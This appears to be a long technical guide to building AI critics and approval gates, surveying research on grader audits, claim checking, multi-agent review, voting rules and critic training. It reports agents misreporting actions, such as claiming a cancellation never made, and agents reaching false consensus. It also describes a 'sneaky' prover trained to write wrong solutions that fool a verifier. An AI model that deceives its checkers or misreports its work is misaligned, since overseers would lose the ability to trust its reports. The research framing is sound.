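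The wrong implementations were hard cases, since their authors had submitted them as finished. In the main experiment, the most common cause of failure for nearly every model was breaking behaviour outside the scope of the request. A critic that looks only at the current request could easily miss that, and being able to run the code doesn't help much if the critic doesn't know what the code should do. The critic should therefore also get the requirements that the existing code has to meet.

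### From suspicion to confirmed defect

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, show how to keep a critic's suspicions separate from defects it has demonstrated. Their main subject is a system that writes automatic graders for AI agents' work, but they also audited existing graders. One of these audits covered 82 tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, with about 43,000 lines of grading code. Each suspected defect went through these steps:

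1. A language-model agent, the auditor, reads the grading code and reports a defect, citing the file and line.
2. A check confirms that the cited code exists and matches the description.
3. A second agent, the refuter, sees only the finding and the code, and tries to dismiss the finding. It may argue, for example, that the auditor misread the code, that another check would catch the problem first, that the behaviour is intended or that the auditor exaggerated the severity. Any doubt counts against the finding.
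4. If possible, the audit turns the finding into a counterexample, such as a wrong solution that the grader should reject but will supposedly accept. It first confirms that the reference solution gets full marks, because otherwise a low score for the counterexample would mean nothing.
5. The audit runs the counterexample and confirms the defect only if the score matches the prediction.

| Stage | Findings |
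|---|---|
| Reported by the auditor | 723 |
| Cited code exists | 715 |
| Survived the refuter | 158 |
| Counterexample executed | 70 |
| – confirmed | 36 |
| – refuted | 2 |
| – inconclusive | 31 |
| – failed to run | 1 |

One surviving finding was that a grader gives full marks to a program even if it assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Of the 38 executed findings with a clear result, 36 were real, so findings that survived the refuter seem fairly reliable. However, not every finding can be turned into a counterexample, and those that can may be the clearer ones. The audit also doesn't show how many real defects the refuter dismissed. The refuter attributed 83% of its rejections to intended design or exaggerated severity and only 4% to invented numbers or misread code, which suggests that the auditor was more likely to exaggerate than to make things up.

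Thirty-one results were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the test environment. Zhang, Bai and colleagues call a finding "confirmed" if an executed counterexample supports it and "static" if it survived the refuter but was never run. Of the 82 tasks, 27 had a confirmed defect, and the count rises to 62 if static findings are included.

The graders that Veritas wrote itself tended to be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. If a known good solution exists, a developer should run a critic's test on it before using the test to reject anything.

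Veritas also has a useful rule that database records override the conversation when both bear on a requirement. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, but the database shows whether the booking is still there. In one banking task, a grader written without this rule accepted a run with no recorded identity check, because the customer had mentioned a date of birth in the conversation.

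### When the tools are wrong

A tool can return a wrong result that looks perfectly normal. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, tested two Claude models on 31 mathematics problems and secretly replaced one tool result in some runs with a plausible wrong one. They compared four policies:

- No check: the model submits its answer as usual.
- Required review: after the first submission, the model has to reconsider its reasoning and tool results in the same conversation.
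- Optional fresh reviewer: the model may ask a new instance, which sees only the problem and the disputed result.
- Optional second method: the model may have the result checked by a different calculation, such as substituting a root back into its equation.

| Accuracy with a corrupted result | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Required review | 100% | 100% |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% |
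| Optional second method | 79.3% | 84.6% |

With genuine tool results and no check, both models got every graded answer right. The optional checks added little, mainly because the models rarely used them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 corrupted runs and the second method in 19 of 55. Their final answers were right in 25 of those 26 runs, though they may have used the checks mostly when the error was obvious. The required review led each model to distrust a correct tool result in one of 31 clean runs, but this didn't affect its accuracy.

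The apparent success of self-review is limited evidence, because the problems were easy enough for the models to solve without the tool. In one run, the tool returned 88/5 for 2x² − 2 at x = 3, and Sonnet worked out that the answer was 16. Each corruption also affected only one call, so in 11 of the 55 runs with a required review, the model got the true value by repeating the call. That would not work with a tool that is always wrong. The results do support having the pipeline run the check every time instead of leaving the producer to ask for it. If the tool may be faulty, checking with a different method is safer than repeating the call.

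A tool can also return a correct value for a different quantity than the one being checked. Polat and colleagues checked band gaps, which affect how well a material conducts electricity, against a database of calculated values. Calculated band gaps are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts below experimental values. The checker flagged 116 answers as wrong, but 107 were correct experimental values. When the checker accepted either kind of value, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero. Before a critic corrects a number, it should confirm that the reference uses the same definition, units and conditions.

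### When no test exists

No program can settle whether a company should enter a new market or whether an essay is persuasive. But answers to such questions usually rest on factual claims, which the critic can check one at a time. First it splits compound sentences into single claims. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, gives the example of a sentence saying that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. A source that mentions only the launch supports only half of that sentence.

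The critic then compares each claim with the text of its source and marks it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, uses five marks: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. The invented example below applies them to a report on a city's cycle lanes and adds a sixth mark for judgements.

| Claim in the report | What the critic finds | Mark |
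|---|---|---|
| The lanes opened in 2023 | The council's report gives that date | Supported |
| They cost $2 million, less than planned | The source gives the cost but no budget | Partial |
| Accidents fell by 30% | The cited table shows a fall of 13% | Contradicted |
| Most shop owners approve | The link to the survey does not open | Insufficient material |
| Cycling has doubled | The report gives no source | Not cited |
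| The city should build more lanes | No source could settle this | Unchecked judgement |

*CompareDR* rightly instructs its checker not to treat a source that won't open as contradicting a claim. The prompt in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) is stricter and treats a claim as misleading if a search finds nothing to support it. That may suit a study of planted falsehoods, but a critic with this rule would reject true but obscure claims.

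The critic should judge the citation and the fact separately. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that sources did not support roughly 10% to 20% of the claims in AI-written investment reports. One report said a UK investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave 3 November, so the report needs a new date. Another correctly put the price of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a page that had apparently never existed, so it needs a new source.

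The right check depends on the type of claim. *ScientistOne* (2026), an automated research system, compares numbers with the relevant lines of the experiment log and asks a model whether a cited paper's abstract supports the claim. An abstract often leaves out the detail in question, so the full text is better when the critic can get it. The critic's own work should be easy to check too. The judge in *Nomad* (2026), which evaluates AI-written reports, returns the phrase in the source that decided each verdict. The critic also needs the producer's record, including its search results. *ExComm* (2026), a study of agents that work in parallel, warns that a critic without those results is likely to misjudge a step.

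Some claims will still have no evidence for or against them after these checks. Veritas tells its graders to mark such a requirement as unchecked rather than invent a criterion for it. A critic can treat a recommendation like "the city should build more lanes" the same way. It can report that the accident figure behind the advice is wrong and name a consideration that the report ignored, but it should mark the recommendation as unchecked even if every fact in the report is right.

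## Deciding what an objection does

A finding has no effect until the gate acts on it. If the gate stops work at every finding, the critic's mistakes become expensive, and if it stops at none, the producer can ignore real errors. The gate has five options:

| Action | What happens | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The next stage can't start until someone resolves the finding | The next step is hard to undo, such as a payment or a software release |
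| Return for revision | The producer gets the answer and the finding back | The finding names what would resolve it |
| Withhold | Nobody receives the answer | A wrong answer does more harm than a missing one |
| Pass to a person | Someone with more knowledge or authority decides | The stakes are high and the evidence is incomplete |
| Log | The answer goes on and the pipeline stores the finding | The fault is minor or outside the task |

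A gate can combine these, for example by blocking a release, returning the code twice and then passing it to a person.

### Matching the action to the finding

An objection's effect should depend on how serious the fault is and how well the critic has demonstrated it. Severity labels alone are a poor guide, because critics mark many mistaken findings as major. A fault counts as demonstrated if someone other than the critic can repeat the failing test, find the contradicting passage or redo the calculation.

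| Severity | Demonstrated | Argued but not demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| High (would change the conclusion) | Block and return. If the fault remains, withhold or pass to a person | Require an answer with evidence. If the dispute stays open, pass to a person |
| Medium (would change a stated fact) | Return | Return once, then log |
| Low | Log | Drop |

The defaults can be looser when a person checks the work anyway. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a tool that reviews proposed software changes, describes three labels: "Important" for bugs that developers should fix before merging, "Nit" for minor issues, and "Pre-existing" for bugs that were already in the code. None of them blocks a change, but a team can write its own blocking rule using the number of important findings in the tool's output. In Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a change still needs a human code owner's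 approval. In a pipeline that runs unattended, labels that don't block changes would let serious bugs through.

Work can contain a real error and still deserve to be accepted. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that filters mathematical proofs for human experts. One model proposes errors, and another classifies each as not real, minor or substantial. Only a substantial error leads to rejection. The system found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it reviewed, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions held up after correction. A gate that withheld every paper with a confirmed error would have withheld all 11. The boundary between minor and substantial also depends on the work, since a gap that is harmless in a proof sketch could cause an accident in a production system.

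Passing answers to a person uses up that person's time, mostly on wrong answers if right ones are rare. With a for the share of answers that are right, r for the critic's recall and f for its false-rejection rate, Nie and colleagues' formula for the workload is

answers read per right answer found = 1 + (1 − a)(1 − r) / (a(1 − f)).

If one answer in 20 is right, an expert with no critic reads 20 answers for each right one. A critic that rejects 36% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones cuts this to 13.8. One that rejects 58% of wrong answers and the same share of right ones cuts it to 9.4. Two methods achieved roughly these rates on research-level proofs.

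### Who may answer, and who decides

The producer needs a way to contest a finding, because the critic may be wrong. *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for weaknesses in scientific papers and handles disputes one finding at a time. An agent that represents the author reads the whole paper, labels the finding fully valid, partly valid or invalid, and rates the evidence for its judgement. The exchange ends when the author's agent gives a well-supported answer that the critic can't counter, when the two agree that the finding is partly valid, or after three rounds. The system drops findings whose combined score for validity and evidence is too low.

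This removes about 40% to 60% of the findings, which saves a lot of reading, but the removal rate doesn't measure how many of the removed findings were correct. The system ranks the rest partly by how much each type of complaint has mattered in the past. It measures this across more than 15,000 conference papers by comparing how often a type appears in the summaries that inform the final decision with how often it appears in individual reviews.

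Critics can also vet one another's findings. In *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026), each critic reviews a paper independently, then passes its comments to five others. The system discards a comment if at least three of the five oppose it. Otherwise, the comment goes back to the critic who wrote it, which can keep, revise or withdraw it. This probably removes many bad comments, but it could also remove a correct one about a problem that only one critic was able to spot.

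Whoever decides the dispute should see both sides at once. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions and then presented each with another model's conflicting answer. The models accepted the conflicting answer more often when it came as a user's reply in the same conversation than when they compared the two answers side by side. They were also more likely to give way when the conflicting answer included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. The models are now old, and the replies were presented as coming from users, not from other agents. Still, giving the finding, the reply and the evidence to a fresh instance in a single message takes little work.

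The decision to close an objection should depend on what the reply contains, not on how convincing it sounds. In Rebuttal Bench, a test in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model marks each reviewer concern as resolved, partially resolved, not resolved or deflected. In several tasks, the reviewer asked for an experiment and the authors provided a weaker one. In others, the reviewer later said they were satisfied, but under the test's instructions the model may not treat that as proof. A gate could use the same marks and close a finding only when the evidence resolves it.

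An exchange should stop when neither side has anything new to offer, with a fixed limit on rounds as a backstop. If a serious finding is still open at the limit, it should go to a person or block the answer, because reaching the limit doesn't mean the two sides agree. Minor findings need a stricter limit. Anthropic suggests that reviews after the first one post only important findings, so that a one-line fix does not reach a seventh round over style.

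### Adversarial Review and false consensus

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested a complete procedure for disputes about code. A critic reviews the producer's work, and a checker reviews the critic's findings. (The paper calls these two the reviewer and the critic.) They work in an inner loop, during which nobody may edit the code:

1. The critic reads the current version and writes a review.
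2. A fresh checker with the same material judges whether each reported bug is real and whether the critic missed any.
3. If the checker disagrees, the critic responds with a revised review, which goes back for checking. The loop ends when the two agree or after five rounds.

The outer loop then returns the agreed review to the producer, which edits the code, records the change and submits the new version to another inner loop. The procedure accepts a version only if the critic finds no faults on its first reading and the checker agrees at once.

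Freezing the code keeps it from changing while the agents argue about it. But under the acceptance rule, if the critic reports a false bug and the checker persuades it to drop the finding, the producer still has to go through another round with nothing to fix. Without a limit, this could go on for a long time. The version for coding agents therefore escalates to the user after seven inner rounds, and the benchmark runs allowed at most two outer rounds for the plan and two for the code.

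Qiu and Gill compared the procedure with simpler designs on 105 programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. MARS is an earlier design in which three critics work separately and a fourth agent combines their reviews.

| Design | Tasks passed | Hard tasks passed (of 57) |
|---|---|---|
| Producer alone | 77% | 35 |
| Self-review | 77% | 35 |
| One critic | 77% | 36 |
| Two separate critics | 75% | 34 |
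| MARS | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 87% | 43 |

Adversarial Review solved about ten more tasks than a single critic and about five more than MARS. The difference of five could be chance. The single-critic design allowed only one edit, so some of the ten-task gain may come from extra revisions rather than from the checker.

The same procedure did worst when Qiu and Gill tested the reviews themselves. They had each design review 100 real code changes, and a model compared its comments with those of human reviewers. The score, F1, combines the share of the design's comments that match a human comment with the share of human comments that the design matched. Adversarial Review scored 0.457, compared with 0.495 for one critic and 0.503 for two separate critics.

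Two cases show what went wrong. In one, the critic reported a real bug along with two or three vague concerns, and the checker agreed with all of them and added another guess. The model scoring the comments judged three of the five to be fabricated. In the other, the critic approved a change that contained a bug, and the checker correctly objected. The critic replied with a confident argument that cited no code, the checker withdrew the objection, and the review left out the bug. MARS caught the same bug. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, meaning that the agents agree without enough evidence. It is hard to notice from outside because it looks like two agents confirming each other. Qiu and Gill don't report how many of the 100 reviews it affected.

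Their remedy was to replace the checker's two verdicts, agree and disagree, with three:

| Checker's verdict | What the critic must do |
|---|---|
| Agree | Keep every finding unchanged |
| Disagree, citing code that contradicts a finding | Revise or drop the finding |
| Disagree, with a concern but no contradicting code | Cite code that confirms the bug and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding |

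The critic must also add any bug that it missed and the checker reports. With these rules, F1 rose to 0.533, the best of the five results. Qiu and Gill wrote the rules after studying failures on this benchmark and then scored them on the same 100 changes, so the gain may be smaller on new code. The score also penalises correct comments that no human reviewer made.

Requiring a citation seems to matter more than a general appeal for honesty. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that telling debating models to value correctness over agreement did not reduce the number of right answers they abandoned. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that agents more prone to superficial agreement gave up right answers more often (a correlation of 0.90).

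The three verdicts don't cover a possible bug that depends on code outside the change, when neither agent can cite evidence for or against it. The pipeline should record this as an open concern and handle it according to its severity, rather than force the agents to settle it.

Agreement can also expand the task. Qiu and Gill ran the original two-verdict version on 500 real software issues. It solved 75.2%, compared with 71.6% for the producer alone, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. One issue it failed was a request to add a single option to a function that writes tables. The critic asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the checker did not object that this was outside the request. The producer then removed an existing setting and added a new reading function, and the patch failed the hidden tests. The producer alone had passed with a smaller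 patch. A gate can prevent this by logging any finding that doesn't bear on the request, however reasonable it is.

### Veto or majority

With several critics, the gate needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose three critics review every answer. Each rejects 10% of right answers and misses 40% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. If any critic can veto an answer, it passes only when all three pass it:

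- right answers: 0.9³ = 0.729
- wrong answers: 0.4³ = 0.064

Under a majority vote, an answer passes when at least two critics pass it:

- right answers: 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972
- wrong answers: 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352

The last column applies each rule to a producer that gets 80 of 100 answers right.

| Rule | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Passed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
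| One critic | 90% | 40% | 72 right, 8 wrong |
| Single veto | 73% | 6% | 58 right, 1 wrong |
| Majority | 97% | 35% | 78 right, 7 wrong |
| Reject only if all three do | 99.9% | 78% | 80 right, 16 wrong |

The majority vote stops more wrong answers than a single critic and loses fewer right ones. The veto stops about six more wrong answers than the majority vote but loses about 19 more right ones. If the gate withholds what it rejects, the veto is better only when a wrong answer does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. If the critics share errors, the results of both rules move towards those of a single critic.

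The majority's advantage disappears when errors are hard to find. If each critic notices a certain error only 30% of the time, a majority of three catches it 22% of the time, which is worse than one critic alone. A veto catches it 66% of the time. This probably explains a result in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang et al., 2025). On olympiad-level proofs, adding votes to a majority hardly changed performance, while adding reviews under a veto steadily improved it. In the paper's best version, the model checks the whole proof, then halves it and checks the parts, and rejects the proof at the first error. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of wrong proofs caught from about 66% to 82% and lowered the share of right proofs accepted from 92% to 85%.

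Some of those lost proofs were actually wrong. Huang, Tang and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejections. Ten identified a critical error that the human graders had missed, and four were nonsense. For a smaller Qwen model, 18 of 20 were nonsense. A veto therefore suits critics whose objections are usually sound.

Adding critics makes a veto stricter because an extra run can add an objection but never remove one, as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) points out. Sixteen independent critics that each reject 2% of right answers would together reject 28% of them. In tests by Nie and colleagues, letting any one of 16 judgements veto a solution rejected more than 10% of the right solutions on two of three mathematics benchmarks, with both models they tried.

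Their own system avoids this by voting on findings instead of answers. It asks the model 16 times whether a particular error is real and substantial, and rejects the solution if any one error gets enough votes. They set the required number of votes so that the system would reject at most one of 100 correct solutions to other problems. The resulting threshold was all 16 votes, and with it the system rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and 2 of 50 correct ones. Under the same limit on false rejections, voting 16 times on each whole solution rejected none.

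A majority vote can hide a useful objection. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied panels of three judges that decided whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or conflicted. In almost half of the cases where the panel wrongly gave a one-sided verdict, one judge had reported the conflict and the other two had outvoted it. Letting any one judge's report of a conflict stop the verdict caught 89% of the conflicts, but accuracy on clear-cut claims fell from 78% to 67%. A pipeline can avoid that drop by keeping the majority's verdict and logging the dissent with its reasons, so that a person can look at split decisions first.

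### A gate that could not approve anything

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) shows how a cautious rule can make a gate useless without anyone noticing. The system searches for proofs about what fraction of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase while the message still gets through, an open problem in coding theory. The known bounds are 3/5 and 2/3. No proof software could check the results, so three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) acted as critics, and all three had to approve a proof.

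Over three runs, which cost $5,694, 12 attempts reached the critics and none passed. In 10 of the 12, approval was impossible because the Claude critic had returned no readable output (eight times) or a connection error (twice). The system recorded each failure as "not approved", as it would a mathematical objection, and under the unanimity rule one such entry was enough to reject the proof. The runs finished normally, and the results looked like ordinary unanimous rejections.

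Blocking unchecked proofs and requiring unanimity are each sensible, but together they meant that a technical fault in any one critic was enough to reject an answer. If each of three critics independently fails 5% of the time, this design rejects about 14% of all answers because of faults alone.

The working critics did stop some doubtful claims. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected. All three claimed that the answer is exactly 2/3, and Gemini called one "mathematically rigorous, complete". With Gemini as its only critic, the system would have announced a solution to the open problem three times. A majority vote would also have blocked all three. No expert has judged the three proofs, and Xu and colleagues can't tell whether catching them required a different model or whether a second opinion from Gemini would have been enough. Ten of the 12 attempts came from the run in which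 Gemini was also the producer, so Gemini was sometimes judging its own work.

### Recording abstentions

A pipeline should record four outcomes for each critic and respond differently to each:

| Outcome | Response |
|---|---|
| Passed | Count it as a vote to pass |
| Rejected, with a finding | Apply the rules for severity and evidence |
| Could not decide | Supply the missing information or ask a person |
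| Failed to run | Run it again, then try another model, then alert a person |

*JudgeSense* (2026) also separates refusals from unreadable output. This helps with diagnosis because rerunning the critic may fix a formatting error but probably won't change a refusal.

The distinction affects results even when failures are fairly rare. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on students' programs, and 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. One rule required a majority to vote "valid", so a missing verdict worked like a vote against. Under that rule, the panel's estimate of how often a model's feedback was right was off by up to 14.8 percentage points. Recovering most of the missing verdicts cut the maximum error to 4.8 points. Missing verdicts had almost no effect on a rule that rejected feedback after four explicit "invalid" votes.

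Tools cause the same problem inside a single critic. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested systems that look up citations in several databases. The models tended to flag a citation as soon as one database returned no match, and a failed lookup could count as no match. They caught more of the bad citations than a conservative rule-based checker did, but their false-alarm rates were 43% to 48%, compared with 5% for the checker. Changing only the rule for combining the databases' results changed the false-alarm rate about 15-fold.

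A critic that runs properly may still reject work because it can't judge it. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) analysed a critic that reviewed agents' planned actions. It found that, on retail tasks, the critic rejected many long sequences because it lacked information, not because it had found a fault. The critic's mandate therefore needs an explicit option to abstain.

An alarm for a critic that rejects everything is also worth having. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests checking programs written by models, and found that programs that rejected every case produced 88% to 96% of all false rejections. Occasionally passing a known right answer through the gate would expose such a critic, and would have exposed the fault in Xu and colleagues' system.

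Whether an incomplete review should block the answer depends on whether another check follows. When Anthropic's tool fails or runs out of time, it labels the review as an error or a time-out and doesn't block the change. That is reasonable if a code owner still has to approve the change. If the critic is the last check, the pipeline should hold the answer and show an error.

### Storing critiques

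Many pipelines save results from one attempt for use in later ones, which can change what a critique means. Xu and colleagues' system extracted lemmas (small proved statements) from proof attempts and from the critics' reviews of them. No attempt passed, so every review was of a rejected attempt, and 24 of the 93 stored lemmas came from these reviews. One lemma was that balancing p with ½ − p/8 gives p = 4/9, not 5/8. The critic was correcting a mistake in a rejected proof, but once stored, the correction looked like an established fact about the open problem.

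The extraction step took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of eight attempts that the developers had told a model to make up, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt. Its rule was to keep only statements that the text both makes and proves, but a critic's correction passes that test even though it makes sense only as part of the refutation. Later searches retrieved lemmas taken from these corrections. Of the library's 1,469 answers to producers, 174 cited at least one, mostly in a run that had no reviews of its own. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this led to worse proofs, and the other 69 lemmas also came from attempts that had not passed the gate.

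The simplest fix is to take nothing from critiques, but that discards whatever is useful in them. Xu and colleagues also suggest tagging each statement with its role and marking everything from a rejected attempt as provisional. A stored entry could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Statement | Balancing p with ½ − p/8 gives p = 4/9 |
| Role | Corrects an arithmetic error in attempt 7 |
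| Depends on | The cost formula in attempt 7, which nobody has verified |
| Status of the source | Rejected by one critic; another failed to run |

The third field matters when the basis for a verdict changes. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), agents that stored what each verdict depended on were nearly as safe as agents that rechecked everything, and they ran 37% fewer checks. The method works only if the agent records those dependencies when it writes the entry.

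Source labels also help when several agents share a memory. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that agents relying only on shared memory almost always repeated a false belief if nothing in the memory contradicted it. Voting and model judges let false claims in when someone reworded them or gave them an authoritative source label. Of the rules tested, only one that admitted claims by type of source kept false beliefs rare while still letting agents answer. Such a rule needs a source label that the agent writing the entry can't change, so the pipeline should fill in the label itself.

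## Training a model to criticise

A developer can improve a critic by changing its mandate, its sources or its tools, or by training the underlying model to write better critiques. Training takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example critiques. In reinforcement learning, it writes many critiques, receives a score called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write critiques like the high-scoring ones. The model learns whatever earns a high score, so the design of the reward largely determines what kind of critic the model becomes.

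### When a prompted model is enough

The obvious first thing to try is a strong general model with good tools. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI built the code reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. With a default prompt and only the proposed change, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also see the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, without additional training. Dedicated training then further reduced the number of incorrect and unimportant comments.

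Whether that last improvement is worth paying for depends on what a false alarm costs. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose missing a real bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth showing only if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being right. OpenAI's reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025, so even a small reduction in false alarms saved a lot of time. A team with a few dozen reviews a week would probably gain more from improving the critic's mandate than from training it.

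Training also makes sense when the critic has to be a small, cheap model. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) first had Qwen models of three sizes, not yet trained to criticise, review one another's programs with access to test results. The number of problems solved fell by a third when the smallest model reviewed programs from a model of its own size, and rose by half when the largest did the same. The changes come in steps of about a tenth, which suggests that each model initially solved only about ten problems, so the exact figures mean little.

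In either case, the developer needs a dependable way to score critiques. Without one, reinforcement learning has nothing sound to aim at.

### Early work: detecting a flaw and explaining it

Methods from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest because the models were much weaker, but current methods reuse their ideas. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI models on human-written critiques of short summaries. One summary, for example, set a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them.

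Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model detects flaws with how well it explains them. They took pairs of answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. To measure detection, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. To measure critique, they had the model write an objection to each answer, asked people to judge how valid and severe the objections were, and kept the answer with the weaker objection. On summaries, choosing by detection gave better answers than choosing by critique, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The same was true of logic puzzles, but critique did better on addition and reading questions.

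If a model is better at detecting flawed work than at describing the flaws, this suggests that it has information it leaves out of its critiques. That information may not be about a flaw, though. Saunders and colleagues note that the model might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries are often poor, and mark the summary down without finding anything wrong with it. A developer should therefore measure a critic's verdicts separately from the flaws it identifies.

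### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, which learned mainly from bugs that people had inserted on purpose. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. They were also asked to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

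The same contractors then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques with high predicted ratings. Knowing where the bug was helped the raters agree on which critique was better. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, probably because the raters agreed less often.

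Longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more, so McAleese and colleagues added a search that lets the user choose the balance. The search makes the critic quote a passage of the code and comment on it, produces four versions, keeps the best two and extends them with further comments. After four rounds there are 28 candidates, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages quoted.

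Suppose one candidate critique has three comments and a score of 2.0, and another has five comments and a score of 1.5. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique wins by 2.3 to 2.0, but with a bonus of 0.5, the longer one wins by 4.0 to 3.5. The developer can make the critic more thorough by raising the bonus, without retraining it.

CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than paid reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience, and raters preferred model critiques of these bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time. For natural bugs in ChatGPT's code, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. A person had already pointed out each natural bug, so the comparison leaves out bugs that people tend to miss.

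Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering CriticGPT's output.

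CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. Of the answers in which it reported a problem, a second person agreed that 24% deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount.

Without the search, CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs it was trained on, and it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs. It also didn't significantly help people tell correct solutions to hard competition problems from incorrect ones. On inserted bugs, however, McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to do as well.

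### Prover-verifier games

Another approach trains the producer to write work that a critic can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had a large model, the prover, solve school arithmetic problems, while a much smaller verifier scored the solutions. (The verifier gives only a score and does not name faults.) Each round has two steps:

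1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from earlier provers.
2. The prover trains in two roles, assigned at random. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, so it trains on increasingly deceptive mistakes. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and the errors became subtler. Early wrong solutions contained several obvious mistakes, whereas the only mistake in a later one might be turning a sentence into the wrong equation.

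The game also affected how easily people could check the helpful prover's work, which Kirchner and colleagues call legibility. A prover trained only to get the right answer became the most accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately than solutions from before the training. The helpful prover stayed as legible as it was at the start and became more accurate, but it was still less accurate than the prover trained only on correctness, a gap called the "legibility tax".

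The game worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, the game became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The experiment covered only school mathematics with known answers. Still, a sneaky prover could supply flawed work for training critics, which would reduce the need to pay people to insert bugs.

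### Rewarding a better revision

Many current methods reward a critic when its critique leads to a better revision. *RL4F* did this in 2023 with a fixed GPT-3 as the producer. Xie and colleagues later applied the same approach to programming. Their critic reads a program and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. The producer then revises the program, and the critic earns 1 if the new version passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The tests are needed only during training.

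For each program, the critic writes a group of critiques, and the training compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of four critiques lead to a passing program, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the two successful critiques more likely and the other two less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

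The results below are for competition programming problems, with a Qwen model as the producer. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Critic | Solved | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Same model, untrained | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| With reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
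| The same, five rounds of revision | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.9% |

Reinforcement learning helped mostly by making the critic less likely to lead the producer to spoil correct answers. The producer had initially solved only 7.9% of the problems. The supervised critic led it to spoil about 38% of those correct answers, compared with 11% after reinforcement learning.

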